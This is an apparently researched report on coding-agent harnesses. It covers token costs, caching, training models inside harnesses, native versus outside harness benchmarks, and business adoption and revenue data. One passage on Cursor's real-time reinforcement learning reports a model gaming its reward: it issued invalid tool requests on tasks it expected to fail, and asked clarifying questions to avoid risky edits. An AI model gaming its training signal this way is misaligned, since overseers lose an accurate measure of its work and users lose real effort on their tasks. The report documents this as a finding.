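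Failed runs also add to the cost of a task. In a test by the Belgian research centre imec, one or two agents in Pi repeatedly got stuck in loops, generating gibberish until a four-hour limit stopped them. imec left those runs out of its cost figures for Pi, so a customer with the same problem would pay more than those figures suggest.

### Lower costs at similar pass rates

The best-known experiment on cost is *HarnessTax*, by Pan and colleagues. According to PyTorchKR's *HarnessTax* (2026), a Korean summary, the researchers work at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and at Arena, which runs a leaderboard of AI models. They tested seven models in Claude Code, Codex and Pi on 30 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks. They made three attempts at each task and calculated costs from one fixed list of token prices.

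*The Harness Margin Opportunity*, by the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), highlights GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost $1.54 per solved task in Claude Code and $0.44 in Pi, or 71% less. Few people would run an OpenAI model in Anthropic's harness, so a typical customer could not expect this saving. *Same model, 5x the bill, depending on the harness* (Fuentes Leone, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own Fable 5 cost about twice as much in Claude Code as in Pi and passed about 97% of tasks in all three harnesses. On one of the two benchmarks, the most expensive harness cost between 1.1 and 5.1 times as much per attempt as the cheapest, depending on the model.

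Seven models, three pairs of harnesses and two benchmarks give 42 comparisons of quality. Tunguz reports that one was statistically significant before correction for multiple comparisons and none was afterward. Chance alone would produce about two significant results before correction. But with 90 attempts per benchmark for each pairing of a model with a harness, the tests could detect only differences of about 15 points or more, and a much smaller difference could matter to a customer. Suppose a cheaper harness saves $1.10 per task but fails five more tasks in every hundred. If each failure takes up $30 of an engineer's time, the extra failures cost $1.50 per task, more than the saving.

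imec's *Does your harness matter more than your model?* compared the same three harnesses on 64 coding tasks with two open-weight models, using processors rented by the hour. Every combination solved between 28 and 33 tasks. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the whole set cost $22.80 in Codex and about $45 in either of the other harnesses, because Codex finished in half the time. imec reports this as $0.35 and $0.70 per solved task, but by its own totals those are costs per attempted task. Each solved task cost about $0.69 in Codex and $1.41 in Claude Code. With Qwen3.8-27B, the whole set cost between $9 and $10.26, so the choice of harness made little difference to cost.

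### When a token count misleads

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a paper by Vats and Golev for the 2026 ICML conference, reports the largest gap, based on 300 attempts at command-line tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, although pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points. With a Qwen model, OpenCode used 1.15 million tokens and Goose used 28,000.

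Goose's token total is hard to believe because it works out at about 13,500 per attempt, or 750 for each of 18 turns. That is hardly enough for the instructions, let alone a growing conversation. Goose reports its tokens differently from the other harnesses, and Vats and Golev say token accounting may be part of the explanation. OpenHands and OpenCode report tokens the same way as each other, and their totals differed by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. Even a real 40-fold gap in tokens could mean a much smaller gap in cost if most of the extra tokens came from the cache.

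Arjmandi (2026) had to withdraw results from *Harness or Model?* because of a similar problem. The experiment compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from any lab, on 80 coding tasks. Some software includes cached tokens in its input total and some lists them separately, and Arjmandi's program counted them twice for deepagents. The first version of the paper reported that deepagents cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. The corrected ratios are 1.3 to 1.6 for Claude and 1.2 for GPT-5.5. The Claude ratio is still uncertain because 58 runs have no record of token use. It could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on how much of the unrecorded spending belongs to each harness.

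Calculating costs properly can change which harness is cheapest. In a technical report also called *The Harness Tax*, Lawrence ran one model in twelve harness set-ups, and several cost rankings reversed once the calculation included caching, according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026). Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found an extreme cost difference when they asked agents to improve a program that predicts flight delays. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, a run cost an average of $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, over three runs each.

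Most of that gap came from caching. The service that hosted the model read 97% or more of Pi's input from its cache, but at most 11% of Claude Code's. At Pi's rate of caching, Claude Code would have cost $0.20. Claude Code got 96% or more of its input from the cache with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the same service, so neither the harness nor the service was generally at fault. *Harbor-Index* reports a similar problem with open models run in Claude Code through the routing service OpenRouter. Customers who use Claude in Claude Code have no reason to expect this problem.

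Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka also found that cost varies a lot between identical runs. Across 25 pairings of model and harness, the most expensive of three runs typically cost 2.2 times as much as the cheapest. A twofold difference between two harnesses is therefore weak evidence that one is cheaper if it comes from one run of each on a single task.

*Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (Weinberger and Hozez, 2026) tested six open-weight models and Claude Sonnet 5 on 24 coding tasks, with 4,644 valid runs in all. Each success cost 5 to 30 times as much in Claude Code as in Pi, at similar success rates. Claude Code had a preamble 12 to 15 times as long and took two to seven times as many turns. Lost caching may also explain part of the gap, because Claude Code's requests to the open-weight models went through translation software, much as in the tests where caching failed.

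About half of Claude Code's tool calls in this study ran tests, compared with 22% of Pi's. Runs with the most repeated checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none, and succeeded no more often. But they made only 2.5 times as many tool calls. Even if cost grew with the square of the number of calls, that would explain only a sixfold gap, so these runs probably differed in other ways. The agents also passed nearly all of these tasks, so there were few mistakes for the extra checks to catch. Some of this checking might be worth the cost on harder tasks.

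### Who pays for wasted tokens

A company that charges per result keeps whatever money its harness saves. Tunguz imagines two start-ups bidding for a $250,000 contract to evaluate 5,000 companies. He assumes that each evaluation takes about as much work as 17 benchmark tasks, and that each start-up spends $25,000 on things other than tokens. At $1.54 per task, the tokens cost $131,000 and the gross margin is 38%. At $0.44 per task, they cost $37,000 and the margin is 75%.

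Tunguz argues that the first start-up cannot copy the second, because knowing which steps can safely use a cheap model or ordinary code takes experience of thousands of similar jobs. But his 71% saving comes from replacing Claude Code with Pi, which anyone can install without that experience. If both bidders did so, competition would probably pass most of the saving on to the customer.

A lab that charges per token is in the opposite position, because a wasteful harness can raise its revenue. If its harness used 50% more tokens per task than necessary, the lab's revenue would rise unless customers ran at least a third fewer tasks. Some users suspect Anthropic of profiting this way. In the discussion of systima's measurements, one user wondered whether costly subagents were an easy way to make money from companies that pay per token.

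Subscriptions weaken that motive, because the lab bears at least some of the cost. Let a customer pay a monthly fee *F* for an allowance of *L* tokens. If the customer wants *n* tasks, each task uses *t* tokens and each token costs the lab *c*, the lab's profit is:

*F* − *c* × min(*nt*, *L*)

Suppose the fee is $100, the allowance is 200 million tokens and a million tokens cost the lab $0.30. If a customer wants 100 tasks at a million tokens each, the lab keeps $70. If a wasteful harness doubles the tokens per task, the lab keeps $40. But a customer who wants 300 tasks reaches the limit with either harness, so the lab keeps $40 regardless, and the waste reduces the customer's finished tasks from 200 to 100.

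So the lab pays for the tokens wasted on light users' tasks, while heavy users get less done within their allowance. systima's team first noticed the problem when their usage meter rose faster in Claude Code than in OpenCode, and systima (2026) took its measurements on a Claude Max subscription. A heavy user who runs out of allowance may buy a larger plan, pay for extra tokens or leave. Capital & Compute, a finance blog, reports that OpenAI charges by the token once a Codex user has used up the plan's credits, and that GitHub Copilot moved to usage-based billing in mid-2026. When users pay for tokens beyond their allowance, the lab has the same incentive as under ordinary per-token pricing.

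The evidence doesn't suggest that labs deliberately make their harnesses wasteful. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), running 120 tasks with Claude Opus 5 cost $114 in Claude Code, $70 in Pi and $162 in openJiuwen. With GPT-6 Astra, the same tasks cost $113 in Codex, $77 in Pi and $158 in openJiuwen. Both labs' harnesses cost more than Pi but much less than openJiuwen, which neither lab makes. Codex was the cheapest harness in imec's test, and in Arjmandi's test the labs' own harnesses probably cost less than the independent one.

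At least part of the extra cost also has an innocent explanation. Park and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex could cost twice as much as their own bare harnesses at similar pass rates, but many of the extra instructions covered things benchmarks don't measure, such as how to present data in the terminal. In Arjmandi's test, Anthropic's harness also read most of its input from the cache, so Anthropic gave up most of the revenue it could have earned from repeated input. A clearer sign of padding would be a harness that used more tokens by default for customers who pay per token than for subscribers doing the same work.

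### How long a saving lasts

Many ways of making a harness cheaper are already public. *HarnessMinusMinus* (2026) reports a method that cut one harness's costs by 76% and slightly raised the share of correct answers, in a test with one run per task. Sometimes changing a single setting is enough, and a rival could copy that in an afternoon. Weinberger and Hozez reduced the cost of a run from $0.28 to $0.07 on five tasks in DeepSeek's harness by adjusting how much reasoning the model did, and all 15 runs still succeeded.

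Customers may be able to cut costs without changing harness. Park and colleagues built software that sits between an existing harness and the model, where it trims tool results, removes finished subtasks from the history and combines tool calls. It reduced costs by up to 35% with little loss of accuracy, and it works with both Claude Code and Codex. If tools like this become common, customers will have less reason to switch to a cheaper rival, which would require them to rewrite their settings and repeat their security reviews.

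The lab also controls how much money a leaner harness saves, because it sets the price of cached tokens. In the example with the two preambles, the shorter one saves $0.33 per task. If the lab halved its prices for storing and reading cached text, the saving would fall to about $0.17. Changing the model can affect the cost even more. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated that GLM-5.3 cost about fifteen times as much per run as its smaller version.

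Keeping costs low takes continuing work because caching that works with one model can fail with the next. A company that watches its token records closely will notice such a failure before the invoice arrives, but its competitors can do the same. The kind of knowledge Tunguz describes would be harder to copy. In the trade-record task, a script with no model scored almost as well as Kimi and Claude, so a seller who knew the script was enough could avoid nearly the whole token bill. A rival would have to learn the same thing about each kind of job, and might need many customers' work to do it.

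## Models trained for a particular harness

A company that owns only a harness has to adapt it to the models available. A lab that owns both the harness and the model can also train the model inside the harness that customers will use. This is probably the strongest argument for owning both, because a rival can imitate a harness but can't copy the trained weights of a closed model.

### How a model learns a harness

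Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the fullest public description of the process. Composer 2 is a coding model that Cursor built from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Cursor first trained Kimi on more code, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts its weights based on the results.

Suppose one of the tasks is to repair the login code in auth.ts. The training system puts a copy of the project on a separate virtual machine, and the harness gives the model the same kind of prompt and tools as in a customer's session. The model makes several attempts, and a program scores each one. Cursor's scores reflect correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, but assume for simplicity that an attempt gets 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. The training program compares each attempt's score, *r*ᵢ, with the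 average score of the group, *r̄*:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *r̄*

If two of four attempts pass, the average is ½, so *A* is +½ for the successful attempts and −½ for the others. The program then changes the weights to make the text of successful attempts more likely and the text of failed ones less likely. If all four attempts pass or all fail, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing about correctness from the task. Cursor therefore uses harder tasks more often in the later stages.

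The text of an attempt includes its tool requests. If both failed attempts requested an edit in a format that the harness rejects, training makes the model less likely to use that format, even though nobody explicitly taught it about formats. Over many tasks, the model acquires habits that suit this harness and may not suit another.

Cursor keeps the training harness close to the product, and runs a second copy of its production servers for training. Some of the scoring is specific to the product, such as a penalty for starting a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When a conversation gets too long, the model summarizes its own work, and the score for the finished task also applies to the summary. Summaries that leave out something important tend to precede failures, so training makes them rarer. Cursor found that this method caused fewer errors than using a separate prompt to shorten the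 history.

OpenAI has been training models for its own harness since at least September 2025, when it released a version of GPT-5 optimized for coding in Codex (OpenAI, *Introducing upgrades to Codex*, 2025). In *How I think about Codex*, Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer who wrote that Codex models "are trained in the presence of the harness". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex*, that model's training covered one particular way of writing edits, called apply_patch. OpenAI strongly recommends that other companies use its exact version. Custom tools can work but need more tuning.

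Anthropic may well train Claude in Claude Code too, but its engineering post on adapting harnesses does not mention doing so. The post describes in detail how to change a harness to suit a new Claude model.

### Customers as a source of training data

A popular product can supply both the tasks and the scores for this training. Cursor built its internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two public benchmarks, and the task descriptions are much shorter and vaguer.

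Cursor bases the scores on its customers' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns the users' responses into rewards, updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The short cycle helps because feedback is most useful for training the version of the model that produced the work. In tests that compared versions of Composer 1.5 on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%.

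These gains are modest, and optimizing for customers' reactions proved awkward. At first, Cursor discarded attempts that contained an invalid tool request. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts carried no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the scoring.

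To use this method, a company needs a product with many users and the right to change the model's weights. A harness maker that builds on Claude has the users but can't change the weights. A lab that sold its model only through an API would see the requests, but often not whether the customer kept the model's edit. A harness maker can change the weights of an open-weight model, so even companies that have never trained a model from scratch can use this method.

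It is hard to tell how much of Composer 2's quality comes from its fit with Cursor's harness. In that harness, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% on CursorBench and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The gain was smaller on public benchmarks, at 14.4 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual, where Composer 2's 73.7% is barely above the 73.0% that Moonshot reports for Kimi K2.5. The gain was largest on the tasks most like Cursor's own, as one would expect from specialization, but the extra training on code must account for some of it too.

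### The same weights in a different harness

Small open-weight models offer a better test, because researchers can compare them before and after training. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, took four coding models and the two general models they came from, all with 30 to 32 billion parameters, and compared their scores in four harnesses. SWE-Lego and Nebius had learned from records of runs in OpenHands, while the other two had learned from other sources. They solved these percentages of SWE-bench Verified:

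| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the starting point for the next three | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, the starting point for Nebius | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

Nebius scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. SWE-Lego's score fell by 44 points in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode could not read the format of SWE-Lego's tool requests. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that training for a particular harness caused these differences, because the general models' scores varied less between harnesses.

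The general models' scores also depended on the harness. Qwen3-32B's scores spanned 21 points, and it lost a larger share of its OpenHands score in mini-SWE-agent than Nebius did. The gain from training in each harness may be a more useful measure. Nebius gained 24.5 points over its starting point in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent. The training helped in all four harnesses, but a user who moved from OpenHands to mini-SWE-agent would keep only about a quarter of the benefit.

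Thangarajah and colleagues think the main cause is that each harness teaches its own way of planning. As evidence, they show that a plan written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised another Qwen model's score in Claude Code from 42.8% to 57.8%. But a plan from a much stronger model can contain much of the solution, so this result is weak evidence about planning habits.

They also trained that Qwen model on 576 successful Claude Code runs by GLM-4.7, an open-weight model. Without any separate planning step, its score rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode, though the 1.6-point gain could be chance. It did slightly better still in a later release of Claude Code, so the training still helped after at least some updates to the harness. Although Anthropic's harness is closed, outsiders trained a rival model for it by redirecting Claude Code's requests to a different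 model and recording the results.

A model's fit to a harness can be specific to one version of it. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a system that improved a harness and a small Qwen model in turn, and tested each change on 102 command-line tasks. Training the model on 30 to 50 successful runs per round, all from the version of the harness then in use, added six solved tasks. Training it on 149 to 308 runs pooled from competing versions added none. Repeated tests typically differed by about two tasks.

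A lab can also train a model to depend less on its harness. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, made three versions of each of five harness parts and trained Qwen models in 18 of the 243 possible combinations. They tested the models in Claude Code, which they had not used in training. Over three benchmarks, the larger model averaged 32.0% before training, 35.4% after training in a single harness and 41.2% after training in the 18. A lab that sells its model to Cursor and GitHub as well as through its own product has good reason to train this way, but the better it succeeds, the less its own harness benefits from the training.

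### Native harnesses in fair comparisons

People outside the labs can only run a finished frontier model in several harnesses, with the same settings, and see whether it does best in the one it was trained in. They can't compare it with an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained in that harness.

GitHub compared its Copilot harness with Claude Code on two Claude models and with Codex on two GPT models, using five benchmarks. Copilot solved at least as many tasks as the other harness in 14 of the 20 comparisons and used fewer tokens in 18. GitHub says the differences in tasks solved were within the variation between runs. It was testing its own product, and on benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks it reported the best of five runs, which favours whichever harness varies more. It gave every agent the same context window and reasoning effort, and switched off extras such as tool search.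 This made the test more equal, but it may have removed some of what the labs built to suit their models. But GitHub also ran the agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with most of their default settings, and the results overlapped there too.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) is a similar test from Scale AI, which had no harness of its own in the comparison. It asked agents to improve another agent's harness, with five models and four kinds of task. The native harness beat OpenCode in 10 of 20 comparisons and lost the other 10. Against mini-SWE-agent, it won 6, lost 13 and tied one. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in six, so it doesn't show that native harnesses are worse, but a large and consistent native advantage should have been visible.

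The best-known results unfavorable to Claude Code come from Terminal-Bench 2.0. By March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored much higher on this benchmark in outside harnesses such as ForgeCode than in Claude Code. Cursor quoted Claude Code's score on the official leaderboard as 58.0%. The gap probably overstates the difference in ordinary work, because Claude Code has to serve many purposes that the benchmark doesn't test.

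Anthropic's figure for Opus 4.6 was higher, at 65.4%. OpenAI also reported a higher score for GPT-5.4, 75.1% compared with 66.5% in Cursor's harness. OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the 89 tasks in Cursor's test, which could explain up to 5.6 points of that gap. The rest could come from OpenAI using a harness that fits the model better or more generous settings.

Outside harnesses were still doing well on the newer version 2.1 of the benchmark in November 2026. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 95.5%, 5.6 points above its strongest baseline, GPT-6 Astra. The method learned from 300 runs on tasks from other sources, so it had less opportunity to fit the benchmark. But the lead is five tasks out of 89, and chance could explain it if each score came from a single run.

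The Terminal-Bench team found little difference between native harnesses and Terminus-2, its text-only harness. On the hard tasks of *Harbor-Index*, GPT-5.5 solved 20 in Codex and 17 in Terminus-2, while Opus 4.8 solved 13 in Claude Code and 14 in Terminus-2. The exception was tasks that required looking at an image. In 12 of the 13 cases where only one harness solved such a task, it was the one that could show the model images. Image support is an advantage, but any harness maker could add it.

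Three comparisons collected by the newsletter writer generray disagree on whether Claude Code performs better or worse than other harnesses. Databricks found Opus 4.8 slightly better in Claude Code than in Pi, at more than twice the price. The Terminal-Bench 2.0 paper found Claude Code generally a little worse and more expensive than other harnesses with the larger Claude models. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found that Claude Code had the worst performance and the lowest cost.

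### Adapting the harness instead

Native harnesses may not consistently outperform outside ones because outsiders can adapt their harnesses to a trained model. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) describes a simple outside harness that matched or beat the labs' published scores, within statistical error, in 61 of 66 cases. No set of tools was best for every model family, so the harness had to suit what each family had learned in training.

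OpenAI makes this easier by publishing Codex's code. In a 2025 AI Engineer talk, *Future-Proof Coding Agents*, two OpenAI employees said they had helped Cursor match its tools to the ones the model was trained with. This gave Cursor some of the benefit of OpenAI's harness while it kept its own.

When nobody publishes the details, a company can search by trial and error for a harness that suits its model. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) reports that a harness built automatically for Gemma-4-31B raised the model's success rate on software security tasks by 32.2 points, while a harness built for another model raised it by 24.5. The second harness lowered GPT-OSS-120B's success rate by 12.2 points, so a harness built for one model can make another perform worse. Building a harness for each model took only a few hundred practice runs. Matching harnesses to models may help much less when all the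 available harnesses are already good. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), choosing a separate harness for each model raised the share of tasks with full marks by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one harness for all models.

This kind of fit usually has to be found again when the model changes. *VERSE* (2026) took ten harnesses that had been automatically improved with one model and ran them with another. On average, almost none of the gain remained. The fixes that carried over were for mistakes that many models make, such as misplacing quotation marks in shell commands, rather than for one model's peculiarities.

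### Parts that expire and parts that last

Anthropic describes the same process within one family of models. One of its engineers built a harness that turns a short request into a complete application. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish early as its context window filled up, so an early version of the harness regularly cleared the window and started a new agent with notes from the last one. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have this problem, so the engineer removed the resets but still had the harness make the model build one feature at a time. The engineer removed that rule for Opus 4.6, which worked coherently for over two hours without it.

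Other parts were still useful. Without a planning agent, Opus 4.6 built applications with fewer features. A separate testing agent still found missing functions in difficult projects, but had become an unnecessary expense on easier ones. These are one engineer's judgements from a few projects, and the first attempt to simplify the harness, by cutting many parts at once, made the results worse. The engineer expects newer models to create openings for new harness designs as they make old ones unnecessary. If so, harness engineers will still have plenty of work, but existing harnesses will lose value as models improve.

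An outdated part of a harness can make a newer model perform worse. When GPT-5 came out, some developers reused instructions that told older models to inspect every file before making an edit. GPT-5 already tended to gather context, so it spent far too long reading. OpenAI advises developers to delete requests for an upfront plan from their GPT-5.3-Codex prompts, because these requests can make the model stop before it finishes the work.

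Sandboxes, permissions and logs should survive a change of model because they don't make up for a lack of ability. A better model may issue fewer dangerous commands, but only software outside the model can reliably block one. An auditor also needs a record that doesn't depend on the model's description of what it did. Much of the code in the large harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied serves purposes like these. But a company can write a sandbox or keep a log without access to a model's weights, so owning the model helps most with the parts of a harness that make up for the model's weaknesses, which become obsolete soonest.

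### Quality or speed

For frontier models, joint ownership doesn't seem to give a reliable advantage in quality. Cursor's own figures suggest that general ability can make up for a lack of fit. GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% on CursorBench, slightly more than Composer 2, although Composer 2 had trained in Cursor's harness and the tasks came from Cursor's engineers. Specialization may do more to lower cost. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the later Composer 2.5 came within two points of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the same benchmark. In a separate test, Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task in Cursor, while Opus 4.7 at its highest effort cost $4.14 in Claude Code, though much of that difference comes from the models' prices and settings.

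A speed advantage is more plausible. A lab can adjust its harness while a model is still in training, but an outsider without early access has to start on release day. If the adjustment takes a week and a new model arrives every eight weeks, the outsider is behind for about an eighth of the time. Learning from customers could produce a longer lead, because customers' use of each version generates the data for the next. But the gains published so far from Cursor's five-hour cycle are a few per cent, and it isn't clear how they add up over months.

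A lab could make its lead last longer by keeping its tool formats secret and refusing outsiders early access. OpenAI has so far chosen openness with Codex.

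## Usage logs, payment data and company accounts

In a large set of payment records, the share of American businesses paying Anthropic passed the share paying OpenAI for the first time in April 2026. *Latest Ramp AI Index*, a summary on a forum for investment professionals, attributes much of this to Claude Code. If that is right, buyers were choosing a product, as the adoption claim predicts. But a payment to Anthropic can be for Claude Code, a chat subscription or access to the model alone, and the records don't show why the business made it.

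### The Ramp AI Index

The records belong to Ramp, which sells corporate cards and software for managing expenses. According to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts one as an adopter in any month when it pays for an AI product or service. The percentages that paid were:

| Month | Any AI supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both labs, at least |
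|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 44.8 | 35.8 | 14.3 | 5.3 |
| April 2026 | 50.6 | 32.3 | 34.4 | 16.1 |
| October 2026 | 56.8 | 40.6 | 44.8 | 28.6 |

The 2025 figures come from Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), the labs' April shares come from the news site The Decoder, and the latest figures come from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). The last column follows from the others. In October 2026 the two labs' shares added up to 85.4%, but 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% of businesses, and at least half of those that bought AI, paid both labs.

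Between April and October, each lab's share rose by more than eight percentage points. Early in 2026, when the overlap between their customers was 16%, up from 8% a year before, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, suggested two explanations for it in *Anthropic's breakout month*. Different teams might prefer different models, so that a company would go on paying for both, or companies might be trying out Anthropic as a second supplier before settling on one. The overlap has grown much larger since then, so few companies seem to have settled. Those that pay both labs have already done much of the work needed to switch between them.

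The index gives only indirect evidence about customers who leave. OpenAI's share fell from 35.2% in March to 32.3% in April. If the sample stayed the same, at least 8% of the businesses that paid OpenAI in March paid it nothing in April. Some of them may still have been using the product, because a business that pays once a year could drop out of a monthly count. By October, OpenAI's share had recovered to well above its March level.

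Free accounts and employees who pay for themselves don't appear in the index. It may also miss companies that get Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, since they pay the cloud company, and large corporations often buy software this way. The sample has also grown from about 50,000 businesses in the spring, so part of any change could come from the businesses that joined.

### Where the money comes from

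A business with one $20 subscription counts as much in these shares as one that spends millions. The top 1% of businesses in Ramp's sample account for 80% of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Kharazian. The median business in that top 1% spends $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business overall spends $16.32. The biggest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology, finance and technical services companies. A lab could therefore gain thousands of small customers and still lose revenue if a few big ones moved their work elsewhere.

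Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Liu and Han found that pass rates differed least between harnesses on code repair. If engineers prefer one lab's product for that work, they probably have a reason other than the harness's effect on pass rates, such as the model, the price or how the product fits into their day. Customer support's share of spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects support teams to choose cheaper and faster models.

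Businesses that have used AI for longer spend a larger share of their AI budget on expensive models. Kharazian (2026), in *Addressing myths on business AI spend*, defines a frontier model as one that costs more than $15 per million output tokens, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 ($20) but not Claude Sonnet 5.5 ($10). Frontier models account for 25.2% of a firm's AI spending after the first month in which it spends $100, and 64% by month 21.

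In Christensen's theory, profit moves away from a component once it is more than good enough. If models were already better than most buyers needed, experienced buyers should be trading down to cheaper models, but these firms are trading up. The firms with 21 months of spending may be unusually technical, though, and later adopters could settle for less capable models. Open-weight models account for only about 1% of the spending, but that figure excludes the ones companies run on their own machines.

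Kharazian's data on when businesses use AI suggest that employees' habits matter. Sunday accounted for 6.3% of weekly token use in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% at the end of 2025. Agents that ran around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on a Sunday, so most work still seems to start with an employee at a desk, who may have grown used to one product. When software calls a model automatically, habit isn't a factor, and the software's owner may be able to switch to another lab's model by changing little more than the settings.

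### Logs from OpenRouter and Okta

OpenRouter gives developers access to many labs' models through a single API. It records every token they use, but its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, so they probably switch more readily than most buyers. People who use Claude Code or ChatGPT on a subscription don't appear in its logs.

That omission is useful here because OpenRouter's customers usually bring their own harness, so its figures reflect demand for a model at its price more than demand for a lab's product. According to AI Directory, as of spring 2026, OpenAI had last ranked above Anthropic on OpenRouter in December 2025. Anthropic therefore passed OpenAI there about four months before it did among Ramp's businesses. If the ranking is a fair guide, many developers wanted Claude even without Anthropic's harness, and the lead changed sooner where switching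 was easiest. But OpenRouter's ranking counts tokens and Ramp's data counts paying businesses, so the four-month gap may not mean much.

In the week ending August 18, 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third on OpenRouter by tokens processed and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by Sacra, which researches private companies. Ranking by tokens favours cheap models such as Luna. Anthropic charges $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so Fable could process a quarter as many tokens as Sonnet and still earn more. OpenRouter cautions that token volume is not a direct measure of requests, users or spending.

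Okta, which sells software for logging in to workplace applications, comes closer to counting products. Its index tracks its business customers' accounts in the ten most popular AI applications from June 2022 to June 2026. Okta divides those years into periods named after kinds of product, starting with autocomplete, when GitHub Copilot took an early lead, and then chat, which began with ChatGPT. This partly supports the adoption claim, because a new kind of product opened each period. But better models made each kind of product possible, and an account shows only that an employer set up access, not that anyone used it.

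### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, on October 26. The amended version of November 2, *S-1/A-1*, added third-quarter results. These accounts cover all of Anthropic's paying customers, so they include the cloud sales that Ramp may miss. They leave out everyone who chose a rival, and a developer who uses Claude inside Cursor appears only as part of Cursor's bill.

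Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months and together provided 74% of revenue, according to Sacra. They paid an average of about $2.2 million each. Around 40 million smaller customers provided the other 26%, or about $230 each. The five largest customers accounted for roughly a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

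Before the filing, analysts disagreed about how firmly these customers were tied to Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) contrasted Anthropic with consumer businesses, whose customers stay out of habit rather than because of a contract. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst called the revenue "repeatable but not necessarily contractual". The accounts support Morningstar's view. Usage fees made up 79% of revenue and subscriptions 21%. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of revenue under contract but not yet earned, which is less than it had earned in the previous three months. Accounting rules let a company leave some short contracts out of that total, but most of next year's revenue still depends on customers choosing to keep using Claude.

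Large companies may have little reason to move. About half of the Fortune 500 pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, and those payments came to less than 0.1% of the companies' total expenses in the third quarter, according to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. Saving a third of such a small bill might not justify a new round of security reviews. The saving would matter much more to a start-up that spends thousands of dollars per employee every month.

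Cloud companies also help Anthropic keep large customers. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September came through its cloud partners. A business that already has a contract with Amazon can add Claude without approving a new supplier. These existing contracts are the kind of complementary asset that Teece described, but they belong to Amazon and Google, and Google sells its own Gemini models to the same customers.

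The share of revenue that comes from Anthropic's own products is harder to establish. Claude Code's *run rate* (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, according to Morningstar. In the same month, Anthropic put the whole company's run rate at $14 billion. On those figures, Claude Code brought in a little under a fifth of the total, and the rest came from the API, chat subscriptions and other sales. But Anthropic says that businesses which start with one of its services go on to use others, so Claude Code and the API could each be responsible for some of the other's revenue.

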